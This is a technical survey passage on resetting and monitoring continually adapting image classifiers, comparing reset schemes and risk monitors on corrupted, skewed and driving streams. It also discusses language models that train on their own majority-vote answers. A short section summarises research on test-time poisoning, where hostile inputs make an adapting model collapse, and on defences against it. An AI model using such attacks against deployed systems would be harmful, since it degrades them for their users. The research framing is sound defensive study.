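RDumb also has fewer settings to get wrong. Beyond ETA's own settings, it adds only the reset interval, while EATA adds a penalty strength and a set of Fisher values that implementations calculate differently. When Press and colleagues changed the factor in the entropy threshold from 0.4 to 0.3, RDumb's average accuracy over the three CCC levels rose from 32.6% to 33.1%, while EATA's fell from 30.8% to 29.9%. At 0.7, EATA's accuracy fell almost to chance, but RDumb did not collapse. Since a deployed system has no labels for tuning, this tolerance probably matters more than a small gain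 in accuracy at the best settings.

The reset interval still has to be chosen, and the amount of data it covers depends on the batch size. With batches of 16 at 30 frames a second, 1,000 steps last only nine minutes, and each step learns from less data. Press and colleagues used 1,000 steps for all nine networks without retuning, which worked in most cases, but they kept the batch size at 64.

Resetting at fixed intervals adds negligible running time. In Lim and colleagues' measurements, ROID took 0.125 seconds per batch with or without resets. A fixed schedule also works regardless of the model's predictions. SAR's emergency reset did not detect the failure of its ResNet-50 on pixelated images, but a fixed schedule would have reset that model within 1,000 steps.

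## Resetting on a warning signal, and resetting only part of the model

A fixed schedule resets the model whether or not it is failing, which is why many of RDumb's resets lowered accuracy. A *trigger* instead resets the model when a label-free measurement crosses a threshold. It can still discard useful learning by raising a false alarm, or leave a failing model running by missing the failure.

### Watching the model's confidence

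SAR's emergency reset uses a running average $e$ of the entropy loss and fires when

$$e < e_0 ,$$

where $e_0$ is a small fixed threshold. Niu and colleagues chose this rule because collapsed models usually have abnormally low entropy. But a model can label every image "geyser" without being very sure of it. At 60% confidence, with the rest spread evenly over the other 999 classes, its entropy is 3.44, and the alarm stays silent. The opposite mistake is possible too. A model that classifies a run of easy images correctly with 99.9% confidence has an entropy of about 0.01, which looks like collapse.

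Mishra (2026), in *RDumb++*, replaces the fixed threshold with a comparison to the recent past. The method tracks a running mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the entropy $H$, and resets when

$$\frac{|H - \mu|}{\sigma} > k .$$

A second version applies the same test to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\sum_c p_c \log (p_c/q_c)$, between the current prediction $p$ and a reference $q$ that represents earlier predictions. The divergence can detect changes that entropy cannot. If the traffic classifier switches from 80% car to 80% cyclist, with 10% for each of the other two classes, the entropy does not change, but the divergence is 1.46.

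Both versions can miss a slow collapse because the running mean falls along with the entropy. Suppose entropy falls from 3.0 to 0.5 over 2,500 steps, or 0.001 per step. A running mean that keeps 99% of its old value at each step lags by only 0.1. If entropy usually varies by 0.1 between batches, the score stays around 1, well below the $k = 2.5$ that worked best for Mishra. Yet if that usual variation is normally distributed, the score will still exceed 2.5 by chance about once in 80 measurements.

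On CCC-Medium, with runs of one million images (less than a seventh of the usual length), fixed resets averaged 41.6%, the entropy trigger 44.2% and the KL trigger 43.8%. The entropy trigger gained 5.7 points over fixed resets when corruptions changed fastest, but only 0.5 when they changed slowest. Moving all weights only part of the way back gave 41.7% with either trigger, about the same as fixed resets. Mishra does not report how often the triggers fired, so it is unclear how closely the resets followed real drift. Mishra acknowledges that the thresholds need tuning and that both signals may become unreliable with severe class imbalance or hostile inputs.

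### Detecting a change in conditions

A trigger can also monitor the images. Niloy, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Restoration of Source Knowledge in Continual Test Time Adaptation*, run a frozen copy of the source model alongside the adapting one. For every batch, the copy yields a mean $\tilde\mu$ and variance $\tilde\sigma^2$ in each batch-normalisation channel. The method compares these with running averages $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$:

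$$D = \log\frac{\tilde\sigma}{\sigma} + \frac{\sigma^2 + (\mu-\tilde\mu)^2}{2\tilde\sigma^2} - \frac12 .$$

The method averages $D$ over the channels and layers of the network's last block, then divides by the largest value so far to get a number between 0 and 1. This number controls how far the running averages move towards the new batch. If the number is more than 15 standard deviations from its recent average, the method resets the adapting model before classifying the batch.

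If fog suddenly shifts a channel's mean by one standard deviation, $D$ jumps from 0 to 0.5. Suppose this is the largest value so far, so the normalised number is 1. If the same shift arrives in a hundred equal steps, the running average follows closely and the normalised number climbs gradually to about 0.05. A detector that compares it with the last ten batches could easily miss this rise.

On streams with abrupt changes, the method works nearly as well as knowing every change in advance. Across fifteen ImageNet-C corruptions in turn, Tent's error was 69.5% without resets, 60.1% with the detector, and 59.9% when the changes were known. On CIFAR-100-C, the corresponding errors were 68.4%, 31.6% and 31.3%. Niloy and colleagues also raised and lowered the severity of each corruption gradually, and error with the detector was 26.8%, compared with 28.1% for CoTTA. Severity still changed by a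 whole level at a time in that test, compared with a quarter of a level on CCC.

The frozen copy can't collapse, so the detector keeps working whatever happens to the adapting model. But because the detector uses the frozen copy, it can't show whether the adapting model has collapsed. If fog lasts all day, the detector resets the model when the fog arrives but not again. The toy model in the appendix to *RDumb* collapsed under this kind of unchanging shift.

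### Flipped labels and dominant classes

ABR, the method in *Adaptive and Balanced Re-initialization for Long-timescale Continual Test-time Domain Adaptation*, monitors how often an update changes the model's mind. The current model and the previous one classify the same images. For every image whose predicted class differs, the method adds

$$c_t\,(c_t - c_{t-1}),$$

where $c_t$ and $c_{t-1}$ are the two models' confidences. An image that goes from 50% "cyclist" to 60% "car" contributes 0.06. Averaging each new sum equally with the previous smoothed value gives the signal $L_t$. If $L_{\min}$ is the lowest value so far, reached at time $t_{\min}$, ABR resets when the slope since then passes a threshold:

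$$\frac{L_t - L_{\min}}{t - t_{\min}} > \frac{\beta}{\sqrt{t - t_{\min}}}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad L_t - L_{\min} > \beta\sqrt{t - t_{\min}} .$$

The second form shows that the required rise grows with time and is ten times as large after 10,000 steps as after 100. With the published $\beta$ of 0.000002, a single flipped image could exceed the required rise, so the code presumably scales the sum down. Anyone reimplementing ABR should check whether it does.

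A reset moves each weight a fraction $\lambda = L_t/(L_t + L_{\min})$ of the way back to its source value, where $L_t$ is the current signal and $L_{\min}$ is its minimum. If the signal has tripled since its minimum, $\lambda$ is 75% and a quarter of the learned change remains. As long as the minimum is positive, a reset removes more than half of the change but not all of it.

A model that labels everything "car" no longer flips any labels, so ABR's signal falls to zero once collapse is complete. ABR therefore has to trigger the reset while the model is still changing. In the paper's experiment with the self-training method RPL, resetting soon after the rise in label flips worked much better than resetting later.

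ABR scored 51.4%, 43.7% and 12.7% on the three levels of CCC, which is 2.1, 4.8 and 3.1 points above RDumb. ABR builds on EATA, whereas RDumb uses ETA, so some of this gain may come from EATA. Compared with EATA with fixed resets in Lim and colleagues' code, ABR's advantage would be 1.4, 3.8 and 1.6 points.

ASR ("adaptive and selective reset"), which Lim and colleagues propose, monitors how far a few classes dominate the predictions. It averages the logits over the batch, converts the averages into probabilities $\hat p_c$, and computes the *concentration*

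$$K = \sum_c \hat p_c \log \hat p_c .$$

This is the negative entropy. With 1,000 classes, it ranges from −6.91, when all classes are equally likely, to 0, when one class has all the probability. Averaging the logits first gives more weight to confident predictions, which have large logits. When Lim and colleagues averaged the probabilities instead, accuracy on CCC-Hard fell to 0.69%.

### Which signals come early enough

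ASR's concentration $K$ is nearly the same measurement as the class bias that Niu and colleagues call inequity. They compute inequity by averaging a batch's features and classifying the result. Because the last layer of these networks is linear, this is equivalent to averaging the logits, so a batch's inequity is $K + \ln C$, where $C$ is the number of classes. Niu and colleagues saw inequity grow at an accelerating rate early in a run that later collapsed, which is good independent support for ASR's choice of signal.

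Other signals appear later or are harder to use. Press and colleagues saw the weights grow visibly only after collapse, and the correlation between features jumps during collapse. The gradient norm rises beforehand but then falls almost to zero, so if it is checked too rarely, a collapsed model could look like one that has settled.

Even an early signal must be compared with a suitable reference level. Niu and colleagues found that severe corruption raised both inequity and feature correlation before any adaptation, so a fixed threshold might trigger a reset merely because the images were hard. ASR tries to avoid this by comparing each batch with a running average.

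### One ASR reset, step by step

With a ResNet-50, ASR does the following for each batch:

1. It computes the concentration $K$ of the adapting model's predictions.
2. The frozen source model classifies the same images. The share on which the two models disagree is $\phi$.
3. If $K$ is at or below its running average $\bar K$, there is no reset. The average moves towards $K$ by a share $0.15\,(1-\phi)$ of the gap, so it moves more slowly when the models disagree more.
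4. If $K$ is above $\bar K$, the method resets a share $r = 0.5 + 20\,(K - \bar K)$ of the layers, up to 100%, starting from the output. It then sets $\bar K$ back to its initial value, $-\ln 500 = -6.21$.

Lim and colleagues start resetting from the output because earlier work on wrong labels found that the damage begins there. Layers near the input may therefore still hold useful learning about fog when layers near the output have begun to bias predictions towards "geyser".

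For example, suppose the averaged prediction gives "geyser" 4% and divides the rest evenly among the other 999 classes. The concentration is then −6.798. If the two models disagree on 90% of the images, the average concentration moves 1.5% of the way towards this value at each step, and reaches −6.738 150 steps after a reset. If "geyser" then rises to 6%, the concentration rises to −6.719. That exceeds the average by 0.019, so $r = 0.5 + 20 \times 0.019$, or about 87%. If ASR counts the 53 normalisation layers of a ResNet-50, it resets the last 46 and keeps the first seven. A rise to 7% would have reset everything, because a difference of 0.025 is enough for a full reset.

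ASR also tries to recover useful learning that the reset erased. Between resets, it averages the adapted weights and their Fisher information. At each reset, it mixes these averages into a long-term store, giving them 10% of the weight. A penalty

$$5\phi^2 \sum_i \bar F_i\,(\theta_i - \bar\theta_i)^2$$

then pulls each weight $\theta_i$ towards its stored value $\bar\theta_i$, most strongly where the stored importance $\bar F_i$ is high. Suppose a scale has a source value of 0.30, has averaged 0.36 since the last reset, and has a stored value of 0.34. The reset returns it to 0.30, the stored value becomes 0.342, and the penalty pulls the scale back up towards that. (The store starts at zero, so after the first reset it contains only a tenth of the real average. Unless the code corrects for this, the first few targets are much too small.)

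### False alarms are built in

Between resets, the running average in ASR can only fall, because it moves only when the concentration is at or below it, and any batch above it causes a reset. If "geyser" stays near 4%, the average keeps falling towards −6.798. After 250 steps it is only 0.013 above that value, and a chance rise in "geyser" from 4.0% to 4.4% resets more than half the layers.

Lim and colleagues argue that false alarms do little harm, because a batch with a high concentration gives a biased update whether or not the model is collapsing. On one order of the CIN-C corruptions, lowering the threshold to cause more unnecessary resets improved accuracy. They also argue that a stream with naturally unequal classes would raise the running average and so avoid needless resets. However, their algorithm keeps the average from rising above −6.21, so a stream whose concentration stayed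 above that level would cause a reset at every step.

Resets do less harm under ASR than under RDumb. On CCC-Hard with ETA, 38% of ASR's resets lowered accuracy, about the same share as with a fixed schedule, but the average drop was 2.5 points instead of 11.55, and recovery took 32 batches instead of 214. ASR therefore seems to benefit more from making each reset milder than from avoiding bad moments to reset.

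### What ASR adds on long streams

With ROID, ASR raised mean accuracy on CCC-Hard from 12.5% to 22.2%, while fixed resets reached 15.4%. The worst of ASR's nine runs scored 20.4%, above the 18.0% of the best run with fixed resets. ASR's advantage over fixed resets was smaller on the first two levels, where it scored 51.4% compared with 49.7%, and 42.8% compared with 40.1%.

ASR also raised the other methods' average accuracy on CCC-Hard. ETA reached 17.1%, EATA 16.2% and CMF 21.0%, about 5 to 7 points more than with fixed resets. PeTTA gained only about a point over running without resets, and ASR lowered PeTTA's accuracy by 4.9 and 7.7 points on two of its nine CCC-Medium runs. On a vision transformer, ROID reached 28.1% on CCC-Hard with ASR, compared with 25.7% with fixed resets.

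To compare triggers fairly, Lim and colleagues added several reset schemes to ROID and switched off ASR's recovery penalty and its adjustment to disagreement. They ran each scheme once per level. DA-TTA resets the model when the stream departs strongly from the source data. Accuracies are in per cent.

| Reset scheme | CCC-Easy | CCC-Medium | CCC-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.7 | 40.2 | 11.8 |
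| SAR's low-entropy trigger | 49.7 | 40.1 | 5.3 |
| Every 1,000 steps | 49.6 | 39.8 | 14.1 |
| DA-TTA's shift trigger | 46.0 | 35.8 | 15.5 |
| ASR's reset only | 50.7 | 41.7 | 19.4 |

SAR's trigger made ROID worse on the hardest level, and Lim and colleagues don't explain why. DA-TTA's trigger improved ROID on that level but made it about 4 points worse on each of the other two levels, as one might expect from a signal based on the images and not on how well the model is performing.

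On the same runs, they also removed one part of ASR at a time.

| Version | CCC-Easy | CCC-Medium | CCC-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete ASR | 51.2 | 42.4 | 21.4 |
| Resets every 20,000 steps instead of the trigger | 49.8 | 40.6 | 17.2 |
| Full resets instead of partial ones | 49.8 | 40.4 | 16.0 |
| No recovery penalty | 51.0 | 42.2 | 20.2 |
| Penalty strength fixed | 51.1 | 42.3 | 20.3 |
| Speed of running average fixed | 50.8 | 41.9 | 20.7 |

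The partial reset and the trigger matter most. Choosing what share of the layers to reset each time adds little, because always resetting the last half gave 20.8% on CCC-Hard. Always resetting the last fifth gave only 16.8%, so much of the damage is evidently in earlier layers.

The advantage also held when corruptions lasted for irregular lengths. On the irregular version of one CCC-Hard ordering, where fixed resets had not helped, ASR raised ROID's accuracy from 16.5% to 21.6%. On four repeating corruptions, ROID with ASR improved from 35.7% on the first visit to 43.0% on the twentieth, while ROID with fixed resets ended at 35.8%. ETA with ASR improved more slowly on these corruptions and was less accurate than ETA without ASR for the first seven visits.

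Lim and colleagues tuned ASR on part of one of the nine CCC-Hard runs in the published average. Leaving that run out only lowers the average from 22.2% to 22.1%. A bigger concern is that the other eight runs closely resemble it, so ASR should look better on CCC-Hard than on other benchmarks. The vision transformer also has its own values for three settings.

Small changes to the values made little difference, but changing the formula for the speed of the running average had a large effect. One alternative formula scored 51.5% on CCC-Easy, slightly better than the published formula, but only 0.31% on CCC-Hard, where the published formula scored 21.4%. Another scored 51.2% on CCC-Easy and 4.1% on CCC-Hard. Tests under mild conditions alone would not have revealed the problem with either alternative.

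ROID takes 0.200 seconds per batch with ASR and 0.125 seconds with fixed resets or no resets. With ASR, it still processes about 320 images a second. Removing the disagreement check saved only 0.019 seconds, and removing the recovery penalty saved nothing measurable, so something else must account for most of the extra time.

### Returning to a stored state

ReservoirTTA (Vray, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) stores several adapted states. When fog returns, for example, the system can use weights already adapted to fog instead of learning again from the source model. This keeps more knowledge than a reset does, but it may also bring back a state that was damaged during earlier adaptation.

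Lim and colleagues added it to three methods and measured these mean accuracies on CCC, in per cent.

| | CCC-Easy | CCC-Medium | CCC-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETA with ReservoirTTA | 48.9 | 42.0 | 1.2 |
| EATA with ReservoirTTA | 51.5 | 42.0 | 7.6 |
| ROID with ReservoirTTA | 50.9 | 40.9 | 13.7 |

With ETA and EATA, it did better than fixed resets on CCC-Medium but much worse on CCC-Hard, where ETA scored slightly below the frozen model's 1.3%. Stored states evidently do not replace a reset to the source weights. ETA's nine CCC-Medium scores match EATA's to two decimal places, which suggests that one row was copied by mistake.

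On the four repeating corruptions, where stored states should help most, ROID with ReservoirTTA averaged 36.8% over twenty visits, compared with 38.0% for ROID alone. These scores all come from Lim and colleagues' implementation, and other settings might suit ReservoirTTA better.

### An alarm with a limit on false alarms

None of these triggers has a known error rate. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) takes a statistical approach to detecting when an adapting model performs so badly that someone should take it offline and retrain it.

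The monitor first needs labelled source images, from which it calculates an upper limit on the source model's error. It then flags every image in the stream on which the model's highest class probability falls below a threshold. For classification error, its estimate of the lowest plausible error is roughly

$$(\text{share of stream images flagged}) - (\text{share of source images flagged but correct}).$$

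If the monitor flags 30% of the stream, and 5% of source images were flagged even though the model classified them correctly, the estimated error rate is 25%. The monitor raises an alarm if this estimate, minus a margin for sampling error, exceeds the upper limit on source error plus a chosen tolerance.

This assumes that, on average, the share of stream images flagged despite a correct answer is no larger than the same share on source images plus the share of stream images that are unflagged errors. Fog could break this assumption by making the model less confident while most of its answers stay correct. Suppose 20% of stream images are flagged but correct, 10% are flagged errors and 2% are unflagged errors. The real error is 12%, but the estimate is still 25%.

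If the assumption holds and the images are independent, the probability of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen level, no matter how long the stream runs. Schirmer and colleagues report that the monitor detected real failures and raised no false alarms across a range of methods and datasets.

The guarantee doesn't cover how quickly the monitor detects a failure. The monitor tracks average error since the start, so after a long period of low error, a sudden collapse raises the average only slowly. Suppose the error is 10% for 10,000 steps and then jumps to 100%, and the alarm level is 15%. Even with perfect estimates, the average takes 589 more steps to pass 15%. After 100,000 steps at 10%, it takes nearly 5,900.

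The monitor has one useful protection against confident collapse. At each step, it runs the adapted model on the labelled source images and chooses the threshold that best separates right from wrong answers. A model that labels every image "car" gets most of those images wrong, so the best threshold will tend to flag nearly all its answers. But the alarm compares the model with its performance on source data, not with the frozen baseline on the same stream. It can therefore go off in heavy fog even when adaptation is helping, and a reset would then make things worse.

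### If the trigger stays silent

A fixed reset schedule limits how long learned errors can last. Resetting only on a warning signal removes that limit, so the model keeps using bad weights indefinitely if the signal never triggers a reset.

ASR's settings for the vision transformer make such a failure possible. The running average starts at +0.69, but the concentration can never exceed 0, so the trigger cannot fire until the average falls below 0. This takes about 220 steps if the concentration is −6 and the adapted model disagrees with the frozen one on half the images. If the model collapses sooner and stays collapsed, the concentration remains near 0 and the average remains above it. The average also almost stops moving, because a collapsed model disagrees with the frozen one on nearly every image. The trigger might then not fire for the rest of the stream.

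Lim and colleagues' runs with the standard vision transformer show no sign of this, since ROID's scores on CCC-Hard differed by at most 0.6 points. On the much smaller ViT-Tiny, however, ROID scored 0.10% whether it used ASR, fixed resets or no resets.

The ResNet-50 settings are safer. The average starts at −6.21, so a model that assigns nearly everything to one class causes a full reset at once. These settings still don't limit the loss of accuracy, because a model can make varied predictions that are mostly wrong. The trigger can also miss numerical failures. In most programming languages, comparing an undefined number with a threshold gives "false", so a trigger written as "reset if $K > \bar K$" would not fire if the weights became undefined.

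Even when the trigger fires, a partial reset may leave the damage in place. In a network where each layer feeds only the next, if an early layer gives the same output for every image, resetting all the later layers cannot restore the lost information. On the transformer, ASR resets every layer only when the concentration exceeds its average by 5, so layers near the input could go without a reset for a whole stream. ABR moves the weights only part of the way back, so every weight keeps some of its change.

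ASR's long-term store can also preserve damage through a full reset. Lim and colleagues tested this by delaying each reset until the concentration exceeded its average by 0.01. On the four repeating corruptions, the delay reduced the mean accuracy of ETA with ASR from 36.9% to 28.3%, below the 35.9% ETA reached without ASR. The delay let more damaged weights into the store, and the penalty then pulled the model back towards them.

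One remedy is to keep the trigger but also reset the model fully after, say, 10,000 steps without a full reset. Like a fixed schedule, this limits how long a learned error can last, provided the scheduled reset restores the whole state, including any long-term store. For a camera running at 30 frames a second, the limit would be about six hours.

On a CCC run, this would add at most eleven resets, which should do only modest harm. If each needed the 214 batches that ETA took to recover after a harmful reset, recovery would take up about 2% of the stream. Clearing ASR's store would also lower accuracy somewhat, but removing the recovery penalty altogether lowered ASR's CCC-Hard score by only 1.2 points.

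The published experiments on RDumb++, ABR, ASR and Niloy and colleagues' detector do not include a scheduled reset in case the trigger fails. In the component test, Lim and colleagues replaced ASR's trigger with a fixed interval, but they did not run the two together. A useful test would disable the trigger partway through a CCC-Hard run and measure how far accuracy falls before the scheduled reset and how much it recovers afterwards.

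## Checking the design on skewed, small-batch, natural and hostile streams

Most of the scores so far come from artificially corrupted photographs, in batches of 64, with all classes equally common. A roadside camera may record only cars for an hour, take minutes to fill a batch, and record weather that no corruption program simulates. If outsiders can submit images to the model, some may try to make it fail. A safeguard that works on CCC can still fail under these conditions, and a reset cannot repair some of the losses.

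### Skewed class order

Lim and colleagues repeated the CIN-C test with classes that cluster in time. A parameter δ controls how unevenly the classes occur at any moment, with smaller values giving more skew. At δ = 0.1, a ResNet-50 had these mean accuracies (%) over ten orders of the corruptions:

| | Balanced classes | Skewed classes |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen baseline | 18.0 | 18.0 |
| RDumb (ETA with fixed resets) | 46.4 | 46.1 |
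| ROID | 48.6 | 48.3 |
| ROID with fixed resets | 48.0 | 47.7 |
| ROID with ASR | 49.5 | 49.1 |
| RoTTA | 29.1 | 29.7 |
| CoTTA | 35.5 | 35.3 |
| PETAL | 37.3 | 21.8 |
| DA-TTA | 34.6 | 3.3 |

The skew barely affected RDumb, or ROID with any kind of reset. Lim and colleagues report that ASR also remained robust at other values of δ. This eases the earlier worry that skewed classes could make ASR reset at every step. Full resets that often would reduce ASR to statistics-only adaptation, which scored 31.5% on balanced CIN-C. ASR scored 49.1%, so it probably did not reset fully that often.

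PETAL lost 15 points and fell below the frozen model on two of the ten orders. CoTTA, which shares most of its design, hardly changed. The parts that PETAL adds, importance-guided restoration and a penalty, therefore probably caused the drop. A long run of one class changes the average features even if the images are clear, so DA-TTA's shift trigger may have fired because of the skew rather than a change in conditions. Other parts of DA-TTA could also be responsible.

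The skew in Lim and colleagues' stream is fairly mild. If the class shares at each moment follow a Dirichlet distribution with δ = 0.1, a batch of 64 contains about 48 different classes on average, compared with 62 when the classes are balanced. EATA scored 47.5% on this stream with a batch-normalised ResNet-50. Niu and colleagues sorted their images by class, so each batch contained only one or two classes. On that stream, EATA scored 0.9% with the same kind of network, while the frozen model scored 18.0%.

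More frequent resets would probably not have prevented EATA's failure on the sorted stream. When all the images in a batch belong to one class, batch normalisation removes much of the signal that identifies that class, even with source weights. MEMO, which resets after every image, scored 24.0% on the same network.

EATA did better on models without batch normalisation. On a vision transformer it scored 49.9%, compared with 29.9% for the frozen model and 58.0% for SAR. On a ResNet-50 with group normalisation, EATA averaged 31.6%, a point above the frozen model, but it scored below the frozen model on six of the fifteen corruptions, by as much as 15.4 points on frost.

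### Small batches

When Lim and colleagues reduced the batch size from 128 to 16, average accuracy across the CCC levels fell, but ROID with ASR remained more accurate than both ROID alone and ROID with fixed resets at every size. Fixed resets worked best at 64, the batch size for which the 1,000-step interval was chosen.

They then tried much smaller batches on one CCC-Easy run, on which the frozen model scores 33.9%.

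| Batch size | ROID | With fixed resets | With ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 49.0% | 48.8% | 50.5% |
| 4 | 16.9% | 17.9% | 25.6% |
| 2 | 0.13% | 5.9% | 6.5% |

With batches of four, adding ASR to ROID raised accuracy by almost 9 points but left it 8 points below the frozen model. With batches of two, fixed resets raised accuracy by nearly 6 points, so learned errors must have caused part of the loss. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from the normalisation statistics.

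Lim and colleagues suggest storing images until there are enough for an update. At one image a second, a batch of 64 takes about a minute to fill. If a camera has to produce predictions immediately, its model could normalise each new image with the statistics of the last full batch and update its weights when the next batch is complete.

They also state that all continual methods perform almost at chance, with about 0.1% accuracy, when images arrive one at a time. That fits networks with batch normalisation, but Niu and colleagues found that networks without it can perform well. Their mean accuracies over fifteen corruptions, in per cent, were as follows.

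| One image at a time | Frozen | MEMO | EATA | SAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, batch normalisation | 18.0 | 23.9 | 0.1 | – |
| ResNet-50, group normalisation | 30.6 | 31.2 | 36.5 | 34.5 |
| Vision transformer, layer normalisation | 29.9 | 39.1 | 46.6 | 56.3 |

SAR beat the frozen model on every corruption when adapting the transformer, but on the ResNet-50 with group normalisation it fell below the frozen model on four of them, by as much as 7.9 points on fog. EATA had a higher average than SAR on the ResNet-50, but its penalty requires clean source images.

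MEMO gained only 0.6 points on that ResNet-50, but its largest loss on any corruption was 2.7 points. Resetting after each image therefore made the worst loss much smaller than SAR's, but gave up most of the benefit. MEMO also took more than 15 hours to process 50,000 images on a single graphics card, while SAR took less than two minutes.

### Driving data

Sójka, Cygert and colleagues (*AR-TTA*, 2023) tested adaptation on CLAD-C, a benchmark of real driving images in which the weather, light and traffic change naturally. They trained a ResNet-50 on the first sequence and adapted it to the other five. They also built SHIFT-C from synthetic driving scenes, training the source model on clear daytime images and testing it on a stream that moves through other weather and into the night.

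| | CLAD-C (real) | SHIFT-C (synthetic) |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen baseline | 81.7 | 93.4 |
| Statistics-only adaptation | 70.6 | 86.0 |
| Tent | 71.1 | 82.7 |
| EATA | 70.6 | 86.1 |
| SAR | 70.6 | 86.0 |
| CoTTA | 71.8 | 78.6 |
| AR-TTA | 82.6 | 93.7 |

Tent, EATA, SAR and CoTTA all did worse than the frozen model on both benchmarks. On CLAD-C, updating the weights made little difference, since all four scored within 1.2 points of statistics-only adaptation, which had already lowered accuracy by 11 points. Consecutive driving images resemble each other, so a small batch of them gives misleading statistics, and the source statistics still fitted quite well. CoTTA scored 15 points below the frozen model by day, but at night, when the frozen model was less accurate, both scored about 73%.

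On SHIFT-C, a second kind of damage built up as CoTTA updated its weights. In the first test condition, a cloudy day, CoTTA scored 89.7% and statistics-only adaptation 90.2%. In the last, a foggy night, CoTTA scored 64.9%, statistics-only adaptation 84.0% and the frozen model 90.0%. The loss from adapting the statistics stayed between 6 and 10 points throughout, while the further loss from CoTTA's learned weights grew to 19 points. CoTTA restores some weights at every step, but this evidently did not stop errors from accumulating.

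AR-TTA adds two things to a teacher and student. A small memory of labelled source images supplies examples, which the method blends with the test images during training. It also blends the stored normalisation statistics with those of the current batch:

$$\mu = (1-\beta)\,\mu_{\text{source}} + \beta\,\mu_{\text{batch}}, \qquad \beta = 1 - e^{-\gamma D},$$

and does the same for the standard deviation. $D$ measures how far the batch's statistics are from the previous ones, and $\gamma$ sets the sensitivity. With $\gamma = 0.1$, a distance of 1 gives the batch a weight of about 10%, and a distance of 10 gives it 63%. (The method also smooths $\beta$ over time.)

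On CLAD-C, the teacher and student alone scored 70.6%. Blending the statistics raised this to 82.2%, and adding the memory and blended images raised it to 82.6%. Almost all of the gain therefore came from better normalisation. Sójka and colleagues did not report blended statistics without any learning, so it is unclear whether training the weights contributed anything to AR-TTA's 0.9-point lead over the frozen model.

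Entropy minimisation did better on short video sequences with resets. *Technical Report for ICCV 2023 Visual Continual Learning Challenge* (Sójka, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a contest on synthetic SHIFT videos, in which the model labels every pixel. Each sequence has 401 frames, starts in clear daylight, drifts towards night or bad weather, and returns. The contest rules reset the model before each sequence. On six sequences, the frozen model scored 54.4 for the overlap between predicted and true regions, CoTTA 56.2 and Tent 58.1. The team's entry, which combined Tent with blended statistics and a filter that ignores uncertain pixels, scored 58.8. The filter contributed only 0.2 points.

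Even with a reset every 401 frames, scores fell to between 4.4 and 18.7 when the team let entropy minimisation change all the weights in the adapted part of the network instead of only the normalisation scales and shifts. Six sequences were too few to predict the final result. Between the start and the middle, where conditions were worst, the entry's score fell by about 4 points on those sequences but by 23 on the contest's test videos.

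Newer benchmarks use real video, though sometimes with artificial corruptions. *ADVMEM* (2025) builds a stream from short clips that each follow one object, then adds corruptions whose strength can change over time. *Remembering by Reconstructing* (2026) notes that most work on continual adaptation still studies synthetic corruptions or changes in light and weather. It also describes the methods as sensitive to their settings and liable to perform poorly when the mix of classes changes. The case for adaptation on long natural streams is therefore much weaker than the CCC scores suggest.

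### Hostile inputs

People who can submit images to an adapting model can influence its weights as well as its immediate answers. *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models* (2023) reports large accuracy losses in four methods, including Tent and RPL. *R.I.P* (2024) reports that an attacker can cause collapse just by sending inputs and reading the model's answers. The danger may be smaller in practice. *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2024) reviewed which assumptions about attackers are realistic and found adapting models more robust than earlier work had suggested.

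The 2023 experiments tried four defences. Adversarial training, which trains the source model on deliberately misleading images, prevented the degradation but reduced the model's performance and increased the computation needed for training. The other three altered the incoming images, for example by compressing them. *MedBN* (2024) found that earlier defences had limited effect and proposed one that can be added to most adaptation methods.

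The four defences in the 2023 experiments do not include an entropy filter or a reset, but how these safeguards work suggests what they can do. An entropy filter rejects a hostile image only if the model is uncertain about it. A complete reset removes what the model has learned from hostile images, but the attacker can start again afterwards. With batch normalisation, hostile images can also affect the predictions for other images in the same batch, and resetting the weights does not prevent that.

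Limiting how long an attack's effects last may not be enough either. The models in the 2023 experiments always recovered eventually, but the paper concludes that the temporary drop in performance could still cause a safety incident. Where that is a real risk, how far performance drops matters more than how soon the next reset comes.

### Language models trained on their own answers

*Unsupervised Layer-Wise Dynamic Test Time Adaptation for LLMs* (2026) places language-model adaptation in the same line of work as Tent and notes that plain entropy minimisation can lead to overconfidence or collapse. One common method, *test-time reinforcement learning*, resembles self-training. As *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) describes it, the model answers the same question several times, the most common answer becomes the label, and training rewards the attempts that match it.

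*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates two reasons why the majority vote can be wrong. The model's most likely answer may be wrong, or it may be right but lose the vote in an unlucky sample. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 60% of the time and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer. The majority is wrong 27% of the time with 9 attempts, but only about 5% with 65. If the model is right 40% of the time, more attempts instead raise the chance of a wrong label, from 73% with 9 to about 95% with 65.

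Training tends to make either outcome permanent. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) argues mathematically that a majority-vote reward drives the probability of the model's favourite answer towards 1, even when that answer is wrong. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) tested a range of rewards based on the model's own confidence or agreement. They helped at first when the model's confidence matched its correctness, but all eventually led to collapse, whatever the settings. The paper still describes them as useful for test-time training.

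A small experiment suggests why short runs may be safe. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) trained a model on 30 problems from a mathematics competition, without their answers. By the end, the model gave the same response every time it attempted a given problem, for nearly all the problems, but accuracy stayed high. The proposed explanation is that its answers to each problem soon all agreed, which left it nothing more to learn, and that a steady supply of new problems would have kept changing it. A deployed model that receives new questions all day is closer to the case with a steady supply.

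Researchers have tried to address wrong labels in several ways, such as weighting votes by confidence or checking answers with external tools. But *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that these methods treat wrong labels as a fixed problem and don't examine how the labels deteriorate during training.

The closest equivalent to a reset is SLOT, which takes a few training steps for each prompt and then restores the model. It has the same trade-off as MEMO. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* instead proposes a cache to reduce forgetting during long runs. Resetting less often than SLOT would preserve more learning, but we can't infer the right interval for a language model from the one that suits a ResNet-50.

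### A worked acceptance check

Suppose a builder wants to install RDumb in a roadside camera. The camera runs a ResNet-50 with batch normalisation, processes one image a second in batches of 64, and fully resets the model every 1,000 steps. An engineer inspects it every 28 days. All these numbers are invented.

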